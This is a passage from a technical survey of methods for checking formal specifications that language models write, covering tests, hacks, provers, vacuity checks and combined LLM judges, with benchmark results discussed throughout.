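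TiCoder has the same limitation as a mutation machine. If all the candidate programs are based on the same misunderstanding, no test will separate them on that point, and nothing prompts the system to ask about it. This would have been a problem with the Ansible request in the first section, which all six models misread in the same way.

### Checking the parts of a formula

In LTLtalk, an earlier system for writing temporal-logic formulas, users accept or reject sample traces. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, object that single behaviours are hard to judge this way when the specification is complex. In their alternative, SynthTL, the expert checks small parts of the translation.

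SynthTL first has a language model break the description into a tree of phrases. One of their examples specifies how a hardware bus, which carries data between the components of a chip, should handle a read:

`G((HREADY ∧ ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ)) → X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA))`

At the top of the tree, the expert sees only that whenever some condition A holds, some result must follow. One level down, A stands for "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high", which the model translates as C ∧ D. C and D each have their own small translation. The expert approves or corrects each translation and each division into phrases, and a program assembles the full formula, which the expert never has to read.

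Mendoza and colleagues used SynthTL with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate the descriptions of three parts of an industrial bus protocol. The descriptions had 268 to 643 words, and the finished formulas 351 to 490 symbols. All six translations were correct. The work required from the expert was:

- between 81 and 117 inspections per formula, with the average item about 2–3% as long as the full formula;
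- between 16 and 37 corrections per formula.

SynthTL replaces one very long formula with many short ones, but it does not reduce the amount of reading. In total, the items to inspect contained 1.2 to 2.5 times as many symbols as the finished formula.

The experiment assumed an expert who always recognizes a correct part, so it measured the amount of work but not people's accuracy. With a 1% error rate per inspection, the chance of at least one mistake would be between 56% and 69%. Small parts can also be ambiguous. Mendoza and colleagues point out that "signal READY holds" could mean that READY is true now, at the next step or always. An omitted G (the "always" operator) is the kind of error that people overlook when they read temporal logic.

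SynthTL also uses a program to check the finished formula against the hardware design. If they conflict, it identifies parts of the formula that may be responsible. When the researchers inserted an error into one part of a correct formula, this method flagged about 57% of the parts on average and always included the faulty one. A stricter filter flagged about 39% and included the faulty part 97% of the time. These tests covered only errors that made the formula conflict with the design. A part that is too weak may cause no conflict, in which case the check flags nothing. When the expert has approved several versions, SynthTL reduces this risk by keeping the most restrictive ones that the design satisfies.

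The better approach probably depends on the expert. Someone who knows the system but cannot read temporal logic can still judge traces, while checking parts of a formula requires some knowledge of the notation. For a formula with hundreds of symbols, though, a handful of traces would cover very little of the behaviour it specifies.

### A language model that may say "unsure"

A language model can also answer the questions in place of the expert. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral answer membership queries about a robot that moves over coloured tiles. The robot had to reach a yellow recharging tile, avoid red lava and, if it entered blue water, dry off on a green tile before recharging. A typical query was whether the sequence "yellow, blue" is acceptable. Mixtral could reason in writing but had to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

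The learner chooses each question by finding two of the smallest automata that fit all the answers so far and asking about a sequence that only one of them accepts. The strategy is the same as with a mutation machine, except that the candidates are all possible automata rather than repairs to a given one. If the model is unsure, the learner asks a different question.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added "unsure" as a possible answer because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it did not know, then gave a definite answer. Allowing this answer improved the results. Asking the model more questions also generally helped.

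The model's answers alone were not enough, so the researchers also gave the learner two recordings of the robot performing the task. In one, the robot slipped into the water and took a detour to dry off. The learner analysed the recordings repeatedly to infer more examples of right and wrong sequences. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the learner usually needed 5 to 15 rounds of this analysis to find a good automaton. In other runs, the researchers withheld the drying rule to imitate a person who forgets to mention it. The model then had no way to work out the rule, but the learner could get it from the recordings.

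A model simulating an expert can draw only on the description and its general knowledge. That knowledge may include the fact that water makes recharging unsafe, but it can't show whether this particular user cares. The experiment also covered only one task and used a model that is now very old. In the published transcript, Mixtral sometimes accepted a sequence after checking just one of the three rules. Current models would probably apply stated rules much more reliably, but they would have no better access to rules the user hasn't stated.

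The learner described above did at least as well as L\*, and often better, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues counted "unsure" as "no" because they knew of no version of L\* that could handle "unsure". *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes such a version from 2006.

### Learning from an incomplete teacher

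The 2006 method leaves a question mark in the table wherever the teacher does not know the answer. Two rows are compatible if they never contain conflicting answers, and a question mark conflicts with nothing. This creates a difficulty that does not arise with complete answers:

| Row | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | ? | no |
| B | yes | no | ? |
| C | yes | yes | no |

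Row A is compatible with both B and C, but B and C conflict in the second column, so the learner must decide whether A represents the same state as B, as C, or as neither. Many such decisions depend on one another, so newer algorithms use a solver to find a consistent combination.

The goal also has to change, because more than one machine may fit the answers if the teacher leaves some cases open. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) therefore defines a class of acceptable machines, and the learner only has to find one of them. Instead of an equivalence query, the learner makes a *validity query*, asking whether a proposed machine belongs to this class. The teacher can also give conditional information, such as "if the machine accepts this sequence, it must accept that one too". A human expert might find this natural, and could say,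 for example, that any login that works with a short password should also work with a long one.

This works well if "don't know" means either behaviour is acceptable. If it means the expert is unsure but a right answer exists, the learner may return a machine that passes every check and is still wrong. A tool that questions people should therefore offer "either is fine" and "I'm not sure" as separate answers.

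Incomplete answers may also require many more questions. With a complete teacher, the number of queries that L\* needs grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether any algorithm can achieve this when the teacher answers only membership and validity queries and may answer "don't know" to membership queries.

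### Learning from a mistaken teacher

A teacher's wrong answers are harder to spot than its missing ones. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky, 2022) describes experiments in which L\* learned from a teacher that sometimes answered wrongly. When the errors were random, L\* performed well and could produce a machine closer to the correct one than the teacher's answers were. It performed poorly when the errors followed a pattern.

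This is probably because random errors do not fit any small machine, whereas a consistent misunderstanding can look like a real feature of the system. Human errors are often consistent.

Correcting such errors requires a source of information other than the teacher. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers membership queries about a task for a robot or other agent. The system compares repeated answers to the same question and resolves any inconsistencies, but to correct systematic errors it relies on the agent carrying out the task. If the learned automaton indicates success but the agent has not achieved its goal, the learner uses the sequence of actions as a counterexample to revise the automaton. An expert who checks a specification before anyone has built the system it describes cannot use this feedback.

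## Tests and deliberately wrong programs as a check

A test suite records what someone has decided a program should return for given inputs, and anyone can reuse those decisions to check other specifications. Researchers use this check mainly for program contracts, because programming benchmarks already come with tests.

### One score for each kind of error

Let T be a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, and let M contain the same inputs paired with outputs that someone has deliberately altered. A specification S then gets two scores:

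acceptance = |{(i, o) in T : S accepts (i, o)}| / |T|

rejection = |{(i, o′) in M : S rejects (i, o′)}| / |M|

If the tests are right, an acceptance score below 1 means S is too strict. A rejection score below 1 usually means S is too weak, although an altered output is sometimes correct by chance. Both scores are needed because a specification that allows everything scores 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and one that contradicts itself scores the reverse.

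Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had language models write faulty versions of a reference program and measured how many a generated postcondition exposed. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, the generated postconditions caught about one bug in eight.

### A faulty contract that experts labelled "strong"

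Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calculated both scores for contracts in Dafny. For each test, he altered the correct output in up to five ways, for example by changing a number or dropping an element from a list. One of the tasks was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 had written a postcondition with two parts:

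- If x is in the result, then x is in both arrays.
- No number appears in the result more than once.

For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5]. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing the first part to "x is in the result *if and only if* x is in both arrays".

| Result | GPT-4's postcondition | Corrected postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | accepts | accepts |
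| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's version does not require the shared elements to appear in the result, so even an empty list satisfies it. The researchers who compiled the collection had labelled it "strong", their highest grade, but its rejection score was only 0.6.

Lahiri could test 64 of the collection's 153 contracts. The scores mostly agreed with the human labels, since nearly all the contracts labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 for rejection and those labelled "weak" scored below it. But at least three "strong" contracts were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, and it required only that no difference exceed the result. A program that always returned a huge number would satisfy that contract.

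Three other "strong" contracts failed the acceptance check because of mistakes in the tests. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A check based on tests can therefore reject a correct specification, but a person can easily find the cause by looking at the failed test.

### Testing a contract that cannot run

Many contracts make a claim about all numbers, which a computer cannot check by trying each one, so Lahiri used Dafny's verifier. For each test, he fixed the input, replaced the program's body with an instruction to return a particular output, and had the verifier try to prove the postcondition. He counted a successful proof as acceptance and a failed one as rejection.

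A failed proof may only mean that the verifier stopped without finding an answer. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the verifier has to check every smaller number that might divide 97. If it stops early on an altered output, the contract is counted as rejecting that output and looks stronger than it is. Lahiri replies that he tests altered outputs only after the verifier has accepted all the correct ones. The proofs for a correct output and its altered version differ in a single value, so he expects the verifier to complete both or neither. This is plausible, but he calls it a conjecture.

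Newer systems avoid relying on it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier to try to prove either that the contract accepts the output or that the contract rejects it, and leaves out the test if both attempts fail. *Verus-SpecGym* also tries both proofs. If neither works, it translates the contract into ordinary code and runs that code, which is possible because *Verus-SpecGym* requires claims about "all numbers" to cover a limited range.

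### Wrong answers from real programs

The 581 tasks in *Verus-SpecGym* come from Codeforces, a programming competition website. In each task, an AI agent reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for the Rust verifier Verus. The agent sees three sample tests, all with valid inputs or correct outputs. It passes only if its specification gives the right verdict on every one of many hidden tests.

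Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from *hacks*. On Codeforces, competitors can submit an input designed to break someone else's program after it has passed the official tests. The benchmark turns each hack into tests:

- If Codeforces ruled the input invalid, the precondition should reject it.
- If the input was valid, the precondition should accept it. The postcondition should accept the attacked program's output if Codeforces judged it correct, and reject it otherwise.

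On average, a task has 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs, along with 78 correct and 55 wrong outputs. An AI agent wrote the software that converts the tests into Verus, and the researchers kept a test only if converting it back reproduced the original text exactly.

The benchmark calls the tests with invalid inputs or wrong outputs "soundness tests", because it uses "unsound" to mean too weak.

| Model | Accepted every valid input and correct output | Passed all tests |
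|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The difference between the columns is the share of specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they should not. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this difference was nearly 19 percentage points, so tests with only correct examples would have greatly overstated its reliability. The low scores of the last three models partly reflect specifications that did not compile. Each agent also had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task, and newer models would probably do better.

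One problem is to pair up all the whole numbers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6, which appeared in two of the hacks.

Agents often failed to specify problems that they could solve. The researchers could test GPT-5.3-Codex's Python solutions to 187 of the tasks it specified incorrectly, and 153 of those solutions were correct. The tasks it passed also varied from run to run. It passed 56–58% of the tasks in each of three runs, but only 35% in all three.

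The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, after excluding 54 that did not compile:

| | Passed all tests | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judge: incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge passed 49 of the 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, or about 26%. Someone who relied on the judge alone would have accepted 359 specifications, of which about one in seven was wrong. The 26 in the bottom row look like false rejections, but some of them may contain real errors that the judge found and the tests missed. In this experiment the model judged its own work, so a different judge might do better.

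### Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs for which a model must write contracts. A verifier checks whether each program meets its contract. Software then makes small changes to the program and counts how many of the altered versions fail verification. This single score does not show which part of a contract needs repair. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote verifiable contracts for only 16.6% of the programs, and on average these caught 89.6% of the altered versions. CodeLlama scored 100%, but it wrote only one verifiable contract.

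Misu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract:

- Precondition: the character lies between "A" and "z" in the standard character order.
- Postcondition: if the character is a lowercase letter, the result is a capital letter.

The precondition is too strict because it excludes characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it allows "b" to become "Q" and "B" to become anything. The contract scored 0.36 on FormalBench's measure. Removing the faulty precondition raised the score only to 0.39, so the score does little to show what to fix.

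*Spec-Harness* instead gives a contract four scores:

| Part | Tested on | Score | A low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | Correct outputs | Share accepted | Too strict |
| Postcondition | Altered outputs | Share rejected | Too weak |
| Precondition | Inputs on which the program runs normally | Share accepted | Too strict |
| Precondition | Inputs on which the program fails | Share rejected | Too weak |

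A contract counted as adequate if it accepted at least 75% of the correct outputs and rejected at least 75% of the altered ones. Of the 14,934 contracts scored, all of which a verifier had already approved, only 35.6% were adequate, and 22.7% had no postcondition.

The most extreme results came from Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and removes any condition the verifier disproves. It produced verifiable contracts for 94% of the programs in one benchmark, but only 2% were adequate. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini kept preconditions that contradict each other. In about 90% of its contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the verifier had nothing to check.

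Two doctoral students also rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. The 75% standard matched their final judgement of adequacy in 67 cases. Most disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, which the standard does not directly measure. FormalBench's measure could score 55 of the 100, and on these it correlated more closely with the students' ratings of completeness than Spec-Harness's rejection score did (0.72 compared with 0.45). However, only 27% of the altered programs it counted as caught had violated the postcondition. The rest failed verification for other reasons, such as running out of time. The measure therefore seems useful for ranking contracts, but less useful for repairing them.

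The separate scores helped agents make repairs. When Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, could see its four scores while working, the share of tasks with an adequate, verified contract rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. These results come from tests the agent had not seen. Claude Code improved less, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, and produced fewer verifiable contracts overall.

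### Proving that a contract implies the right answer

Altered outputs cover only some of the possible wrong answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that rules out every wrong answer for a given input. The check works because Dafny, when verifying a program that calls another, uses only the called program's contract and ignores its code.

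Suppose a program should return a position where a value occurs in an array, counting from zero, or -1 if there is none. For the value 3 and the array [3,2,1,3], a test asserts that the result is 0 or 3. The verifier can prove this only if the contract excludes every other result. A contract that also allowed 2 would fail the test, even if the program never returned 2.

Lahiri had considered a similar check that required the contract to imply one particular output. He rejected it because some tasks have several correct outputs, such as both [4,5] and [5,4]. Faria and colleagues avoid this problem by listing all the correct outputs, but the test writer has to know them all.

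The researchers applied the check to 110 Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 received each program with its comments and tests, and had to add the contract and whatever else the verifier needed. Within eight attempts, the two models together solved 108 programs, meaning they produced a version that passed both the verifier and the tests. The researchers then compared the contracts for all 110 programs with expert-written ones by hand, using Claude's first attempt for the two unsolved programs. They found 106 (96.4%) logically equivalent.

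This is much higher than the scores on *Verus-SpecGym*, but the task was easier. The models could see working code and the tests, and most of the programs were short exercises from a public benchmark.

The other four contracts matched the code but not the description. In one, the description allowed any position of a value, but the code happened to return the first position and the contract required it. The test above cannot detect this, because a contract that allows only 0 still implies "0 or 3". The remaining three had preconditions that were too weak.

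Faria and colleagues therefore added *negative tests*, which are statements the verifier should fail to prove. In the example, it should fail to prove that the result is 0, because 3 is also allowed. With feedback from negative tests, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts. The researchers conclude that their tests exposed every defect, but this is true only after they added the negative tests. About 4% of the contracts had been unfaithful in ways the ordinary tests missed.

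The same idea can work on larger projects. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) used similar small tests to find and automatically repair gaps in specifications that AI agents had written for a well-known algorithms textbook.

### Shuffled answers

In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) present a system that breaks a description into smaller parts and formalizes them one at a time. To get wrong outputs for their evaluation, they shuffled the correct ones, pairing each input with five answers to other inputs. A specification had to accept every correct pair and reject more than half of the shuffled ones.

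They compared Expecto with two prompts from Endres and colleagues, one asking for a detailed postcondition and the other for a simple one. For Defects4J, they used the original tests, and a specification had to accept all the normal behaviour and detect the real bug. The table shows how many specifications met both requirements:

| Benchmark | Expecto | Detailed prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
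| HumanEval+ (164 short problems) | 103 | 86 | 83 |
| APPS (127 competition problems) | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| Defects4J (501 Java methods) | 42 | 6 | 14 |

Expecto did best on all three, and on the first two it kept its lead when the researchers changed the 50% threshold. But shuffled answers are often easy to reject. They expose a vague specification, such as one that requires only that the answer be "YES" or "NO", but can miss a subtler fault like the one in GPT-4's postcondition for shared elements. Lahiri used three tests for that task, with the correct results [4,5], [3,4] and [13,14]. Swapping these results between tests always introduces a number that is not in both arrays, so the postcondition rejects every incorrect pairing. It would score 100% and pass Expecto's evaluation, even though it accepts an empty list.

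The Defects4J results suggest that real bugs are much harder to catch. Only 8% of Expecto's 501 specifications met both requirements there, compared with 63% on HumanEval+. Another 401 accepted all the normal behaviour but missed the bug. The Java methods are also more complex than the short HumanEval+ problems, so the kind of wrong output does not explain the whole difference.

### Whose intent do the tests reflect?

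A failed test shows that a specification doesn't match what the person who wrote the test expected. Lahiri's collection includes an ambiguous request to remove duplicates. GPT-4 wrote its contract for one reading, but the tests were written for the other, so a contract that would have suited some users failed.

One reply is to let the user decide. Endres and colleagues show how GPT-4 can write a postcondition for each reading of such a request, so that a programmer can pick the one they meant. TiCoder does the same with tests. The objection is also weak for Codeforces problems. The people who set a problem decide which answers count as correct, so their tests are close to being the author's own answers.

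The objection is more serious when specifications are judged against a reference program. In FormalBench and *Spec-Harness*, models must describe what a program does, and *Spec-Harness* also replaces the program's name to hide its purpose. A high score therefore shows only that the contract matches the code, which may not do what anyone wanted. Le-Cong and colleagues reduced this risk by reviewing their programs against the descriptions. Of 824 programs that had passed all the existing tests, they kept only 700, which also suggests that those tests were weak. Misu and colleagues took most of their programs from this reviewed set.

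Even a correct program can be a poor guide to which inputs its author meant to allow. One description in the Dafny study requires an array with at least one element, but the program also handles an empty array safely. Faria and colleagues treat a contract that allows the empty array as too weak because it departs from the description. Under the rules of *Spec-Harness*, the empty array would be valid because the program runs normally on it, so a contract that followed the description would lose points for being too strict. Both approaches are valid but measure different things, and the one used by Faria and colleagues is better suited to checking whether a specification matches a description.

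A specification that rejects artificial errors, such as a number increased by 1, may still accept the mistakes that programmers and models actually make. Lahiri acknowledges this in his 2026 article and argues that altered outputs should resemble natural mistakes. Codeforces hacks are the best solution so far, because the wrong outputs come from programs that people believed were correct. They caught errors that the official tests could not, since official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs.

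Hacks still cover only the mistakes that competitors happened to make. *Verus-SpecGym* estimates that a few dozen tests of each kind would reveal most of the faulty specifications it found, and that further tests add little. But this estimate leaves out specifications whose faults even the full set of tests would miss. Most software also has no crowd of competitors trying to break it, so its developers would have to think of the wrong outputs themselves.

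## What compilers, provers and other mechanical checks can show

Tests need someone to decide the right outputs in advance. Compilers, model checkers and provers do not, because they apply fixed rules to the specification itself. What a pass establishes differs greatly from one check to the next:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Any error of meaning |
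| Type checking | Every name exists, and every operation applies to the right kind of object | A wrong claim about the right kind of object |
| Model checking | A finite version of the system never breaks the listed properties | Properties that nobody listed, and errors in larger versions |
| Proof against an implementation | One program meets the specification on every allowed input | Wrong programs that would meet it too |
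| Vacuity test | The tool found no sign that the specification is empty or contradictory | A consistent specification of the wrong thing |

### Specifications that compile

A specification can pass the first two checks and still rule out every possible answer. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. One task was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled, but it required every position where the result occurs to be no later than every position where a longest string occurs. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which no output can satisfy.

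A failure to compile is also weak evidence that a specification's meaning is wrong. The three strongest models in the study wrote 156 specifications that did not compile. Type errors, such as using a natural number where Rocq required an integer, caused 45% of these failures, and missing imports caused 22%. An engineer could fix many of these errors without reconsidering what the specification should mean.

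### What "semantic correctness" meant in a study of TLA+

TLA+ is a language for specifying distributed systems, such as databases that run on many computers. A TLA+ specification defines the possible starting states and the allowed steps between states. A model checker called TLC explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach. A separate configuration file sets the size of that version and lists the properties to check.

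*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 descriptions with four kinds of prompt, for 650 attempts per kind. The paper reports that at most 26.6% of attempts were syntactically correct, meaning that the parser accepted the output, and at most 8.6% were semantically correct, meaning that TLC also ran the output with the configuration file and found no violation. Nobody compared the output's behaviour with that of the original specification.

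The 26.6% figure is for a prompt with three worked examples, and the 8.6% figure is for a "progressive" prompt that also explained the parts of a specification. With the progressive prompt, 162 attempts parsed, and 56 of those (about a third) passed TLC.

No attempt passed TLC with any of the other three prompts, and the researchers conclude that only progressive prompting works. Their own breakdown of the failures suggests a simpler explanation. With the worked-examples prompt, 159 attempts failed because TLC could not find a module that the specification imported. The researchers class these as infrastructure failures and only 18 as genuine. In a separate test with the same kind of prompt, GPT-5 passed TLC on 7 of the 26 tasks. Even the "genuine" failures were all invalid configurations, not violated properties. The 8.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often the models described the right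 system.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examined this problem by giving 100 descriptions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 300 outputs, 30 passed TLC. Among the failures, 64% were well-formed specifications that did not match the configuration file, often because a name differed. One model, for example, called its main formula `Spec` where the file used `HC`. When the prompt supplied the names, the strongest model's pass rate rose from 16% to 26%. A strict interface can therefore cause many false rejections.

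False acceptances are also possible, because the configuration file only names the properties and the generated specification defines them. One of the benchmark's systems is a 12-hour clock whose only property is that the hour stays between 1 and 12, so a clock that always stays at 12 would satisfy it.

The researchers therefore counted a pass as substantive only if the system reached more than one state and the property concerned its behaviour, not just the permitted values of its variables. Twelve of the 30 passes qualified, which lowers the rate from 10% to 4%. Nine of the others never left their starting state although the originals did, so they were certainly wrong. In the remaining nine, the property covered only the permitted values. Some of these may be faithful, since even a perfect version of the clock would fail this test.

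A still stricter test gives 1.7%, but it seems badly designed. It replaces each checked property with `TRUE`, runs TLC again, and counts the original pass as meaningful only if the new run fails. A specification that satisfies a real property normally also satisfies `TRUE`, so most good specifications should fail this test. The new run can fail only if the replaced formula also has another role, such as defining the clock's starting state.

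### When a proof fails

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every allowed input, but a wrong program can still pass if the specification is too weak, as the sorting contract in the first section showed.

A failed proof is harder to interpret. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) describes two preconditions with the same meaning. Dafny's verifier could use only one of them, and verification failed with the other even though nothing was wrong with the specification.

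Yang and colleagues call the general problem "evaluation duality". When a proof fails, either the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. Testing whether the prover is good enough requires specifications known to be correct, but testing whether the specifications are correct requires a good prover.

The COINS method reduces the difficulty by proving only that a specification accepts particular test cases. If the specification accepts a case, the prover finds a proof with some probability p, and if it rejects the case, no valid proof exists. A proof therefore shows that the specification accepts the case, but a failure to find one doesn't show that the specification rejects it. Suppose that a specification accepts 90 of 100 test cases and p is 0.5. On average, the prover fails on 45 of the accepted cases and all 10 of the rejected ones, so 45 of the 55 failures (82%) are due to the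 prover rather than the specification.

The researchers wrote specifications by hand for all 164 problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval and reviewed one another's work, which took several person-weeks. They treated these specifications as correct, so that failed proofs could mostly be attributed to the prover. Six models tried to prove that each specification accepts all of its test cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, proving the first test case for 124 problems but all of the test cases for only 50 (30.49%).

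Part of the reason is that each problem has 756 tests on average. A prover that succeeded on each test independently with 99.9% probability would still complete all 756 less than half the time.

Yang and colleagues then used Gemini to check the specifications that the six models had written. Gemini's own did best, with 28.05% passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1's did worst, with 1.22%. Gemini's score was close to that of the experts' specifications, of which 30% passed. Because the same prover checked them all, the comparison between models is more informative than the scores themselves.

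A model can score higher than the experts, however, because some correct specifications are easier to prove things about than others. On 30 problems, at least one model's specification passed and the experts' did not. The experts' score is also a sound reference point only if their specifications are correct, which the researchers do not claim is beyond doubt.

A weak prover can also miss specifications that are too weak. COINS tests ten wrong outputs per problem, and a specification fails only if Gemini proves that it accepts one of them. An output counts as rejected if Gemini judges that the specification rejects it, or if Gemini tries to prove acceptance and fails. All 107 generated specifications that had accepted every correct output also passed this test. Yang and colleagues attribute this to thorough tests and simple problems, but missed proofs could explain some of it. *Spec-Harness*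 avoids this problem by leaving out cases where it can prove neither acceptance nor rejection.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and provers have become much better since. A failed proof is now more likely to indicate a real fault, but it still does not prove that there is one.

### Proofs from contradictory assumptions

A successful proof can also be worthless if the assumptions contradict each other. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, use the assumptions n < 3 and 5 < n as an example. With an absurd conclusion added, the theorem might be:

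`theorem absurd (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 1 = 2`

Lean accepts a proof of this because the two assumptions contradict each other. They give 5 < n < 3, and so 5 < 3, which is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement, including 1 = 2. The theorem is only about numbers that are both below 3 and above 5, and no such numbers exist, so it has no counterexample.

Contracts have the same weakness, as Houdini's contradictory preconditions showed in the previous section. Wang and colleagues point out that every program also satisfies a contract whose postcondition is always true.

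In temporal logic, whether a specification passes vacuously can depend on the system as well as the formula. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the example "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds". A system in which p never holds satisfies this formula whatever happens to q. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues reported that such passes always revealed a real problem, though it could be in the design or its assumed environment rather than the specification.

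Tools can look for emptiness in several ways:

- Che and colleagues replace a theorem's conclusion with `False` and run automatic provers. If one succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.
- Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, take a finished proof and replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion.
- *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a cheaper check for Dafny, which asks whether at least one postcondition refers to the separate specification that the code should meet.

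In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that had passed Dafny's verifier failed the third check, which looks only for a reference to a specification in the postcondition. The failure rate was about 98% for a different system, but that system was not designed to link its postconditions to specifications this way. A postcondition that refers to an always-true specification still passes the check.

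### Combining mechanical checks with language models

Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. They accept a statement only if it passes three kinds of check:

1. *Semantic checks.* GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the original. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean back into English without seeing the original or any comments in the code, and GPT-5.5 compares this *back-translation* with the source.
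2. *Numerical sampling.* A program turns the statement into numerical calculations, picks points from its stated domain and tests whether the formula holds there. For Γ(z)Γ(1−z) = π/sin(πz), it calculates both sides at each point.
3. *Vacuity checks.* Besides the placeholder test, a program checks whether trivial proof methods are enough to prove the statement.

The mechanical checks do not apply everywhere. Sampling cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, and the placeholder test needs a finished proof.

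The researchers compared the combination with single judges on three datasets: 471 statements from their own project, many deliberately altered; 351 graduate-level statements from the Beyond Compilation collection; and 367 statements from ProofNet. Their main measure, the *accepted-error rate*, is the share of accepted statements that are labelled incorrect in the dataset. LeanScorer, in the last row, uses a language model to grade each component of a statement separately.

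| Method | Accepted-error rate: own project | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet | Correct statements flagged: own project | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% | 4.0% | 12.6% | 54.4% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

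The combination had the lowest accepted-error rate on all three datasets, but it flagged many more correct statements than the single judges did. Mei and Douglas consider this acceptable because other agents and, if necessary, human experts review the flags. Any method can lower its accepted-error rate by rejecting more statements, but the combination beat LeanScorer on both measures on two of the datasets, so strictness alone does not explain the result.

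The accepted-error rate also depends on the share of incorrect statements in a dataset, which is 61% in the researchers' own dataset. Of the 289 incorrect statements there, the combination accepted 5 and GPT-5.5 accepted 28. This dataset also favours the combination, because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of the incorrect statements.

Most of the improvement on the other two datasets seems to come from the second reading by a language model. In the researchers' audit, the semantic checks caught 183 of the ProofNet statements labelled incorrect and 101 of those in Beyond Compilation. Adding the mechanical checks raised these totals only to 186 and 102.

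### Defects in data labelled correct

The mechanical checks were much more useful for exposing faults in the labels. In Beyond Compilation, numerical sampling flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and expert review found a defect in every one. Across all the checks, the review found 61 defects among the 245 statements labelled correct. It also found 2 in ProofNet and 205 in RLM25, a set of 621 statements from research projects that the researchers had assumed were correct.

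The checks therefore flag a smaller share of correct statements than the table suggests. Of the 184 statements that remain after removing the 61 defective ones from Beyond Compilation, the checks wrongly flagged 35, or 19%. But the reviewers concentrated on flagged statements, so some accepted statements may have defects that neither the checks nor the labels reveal. If so, the true accepted-error rate is higher than 1.9%.

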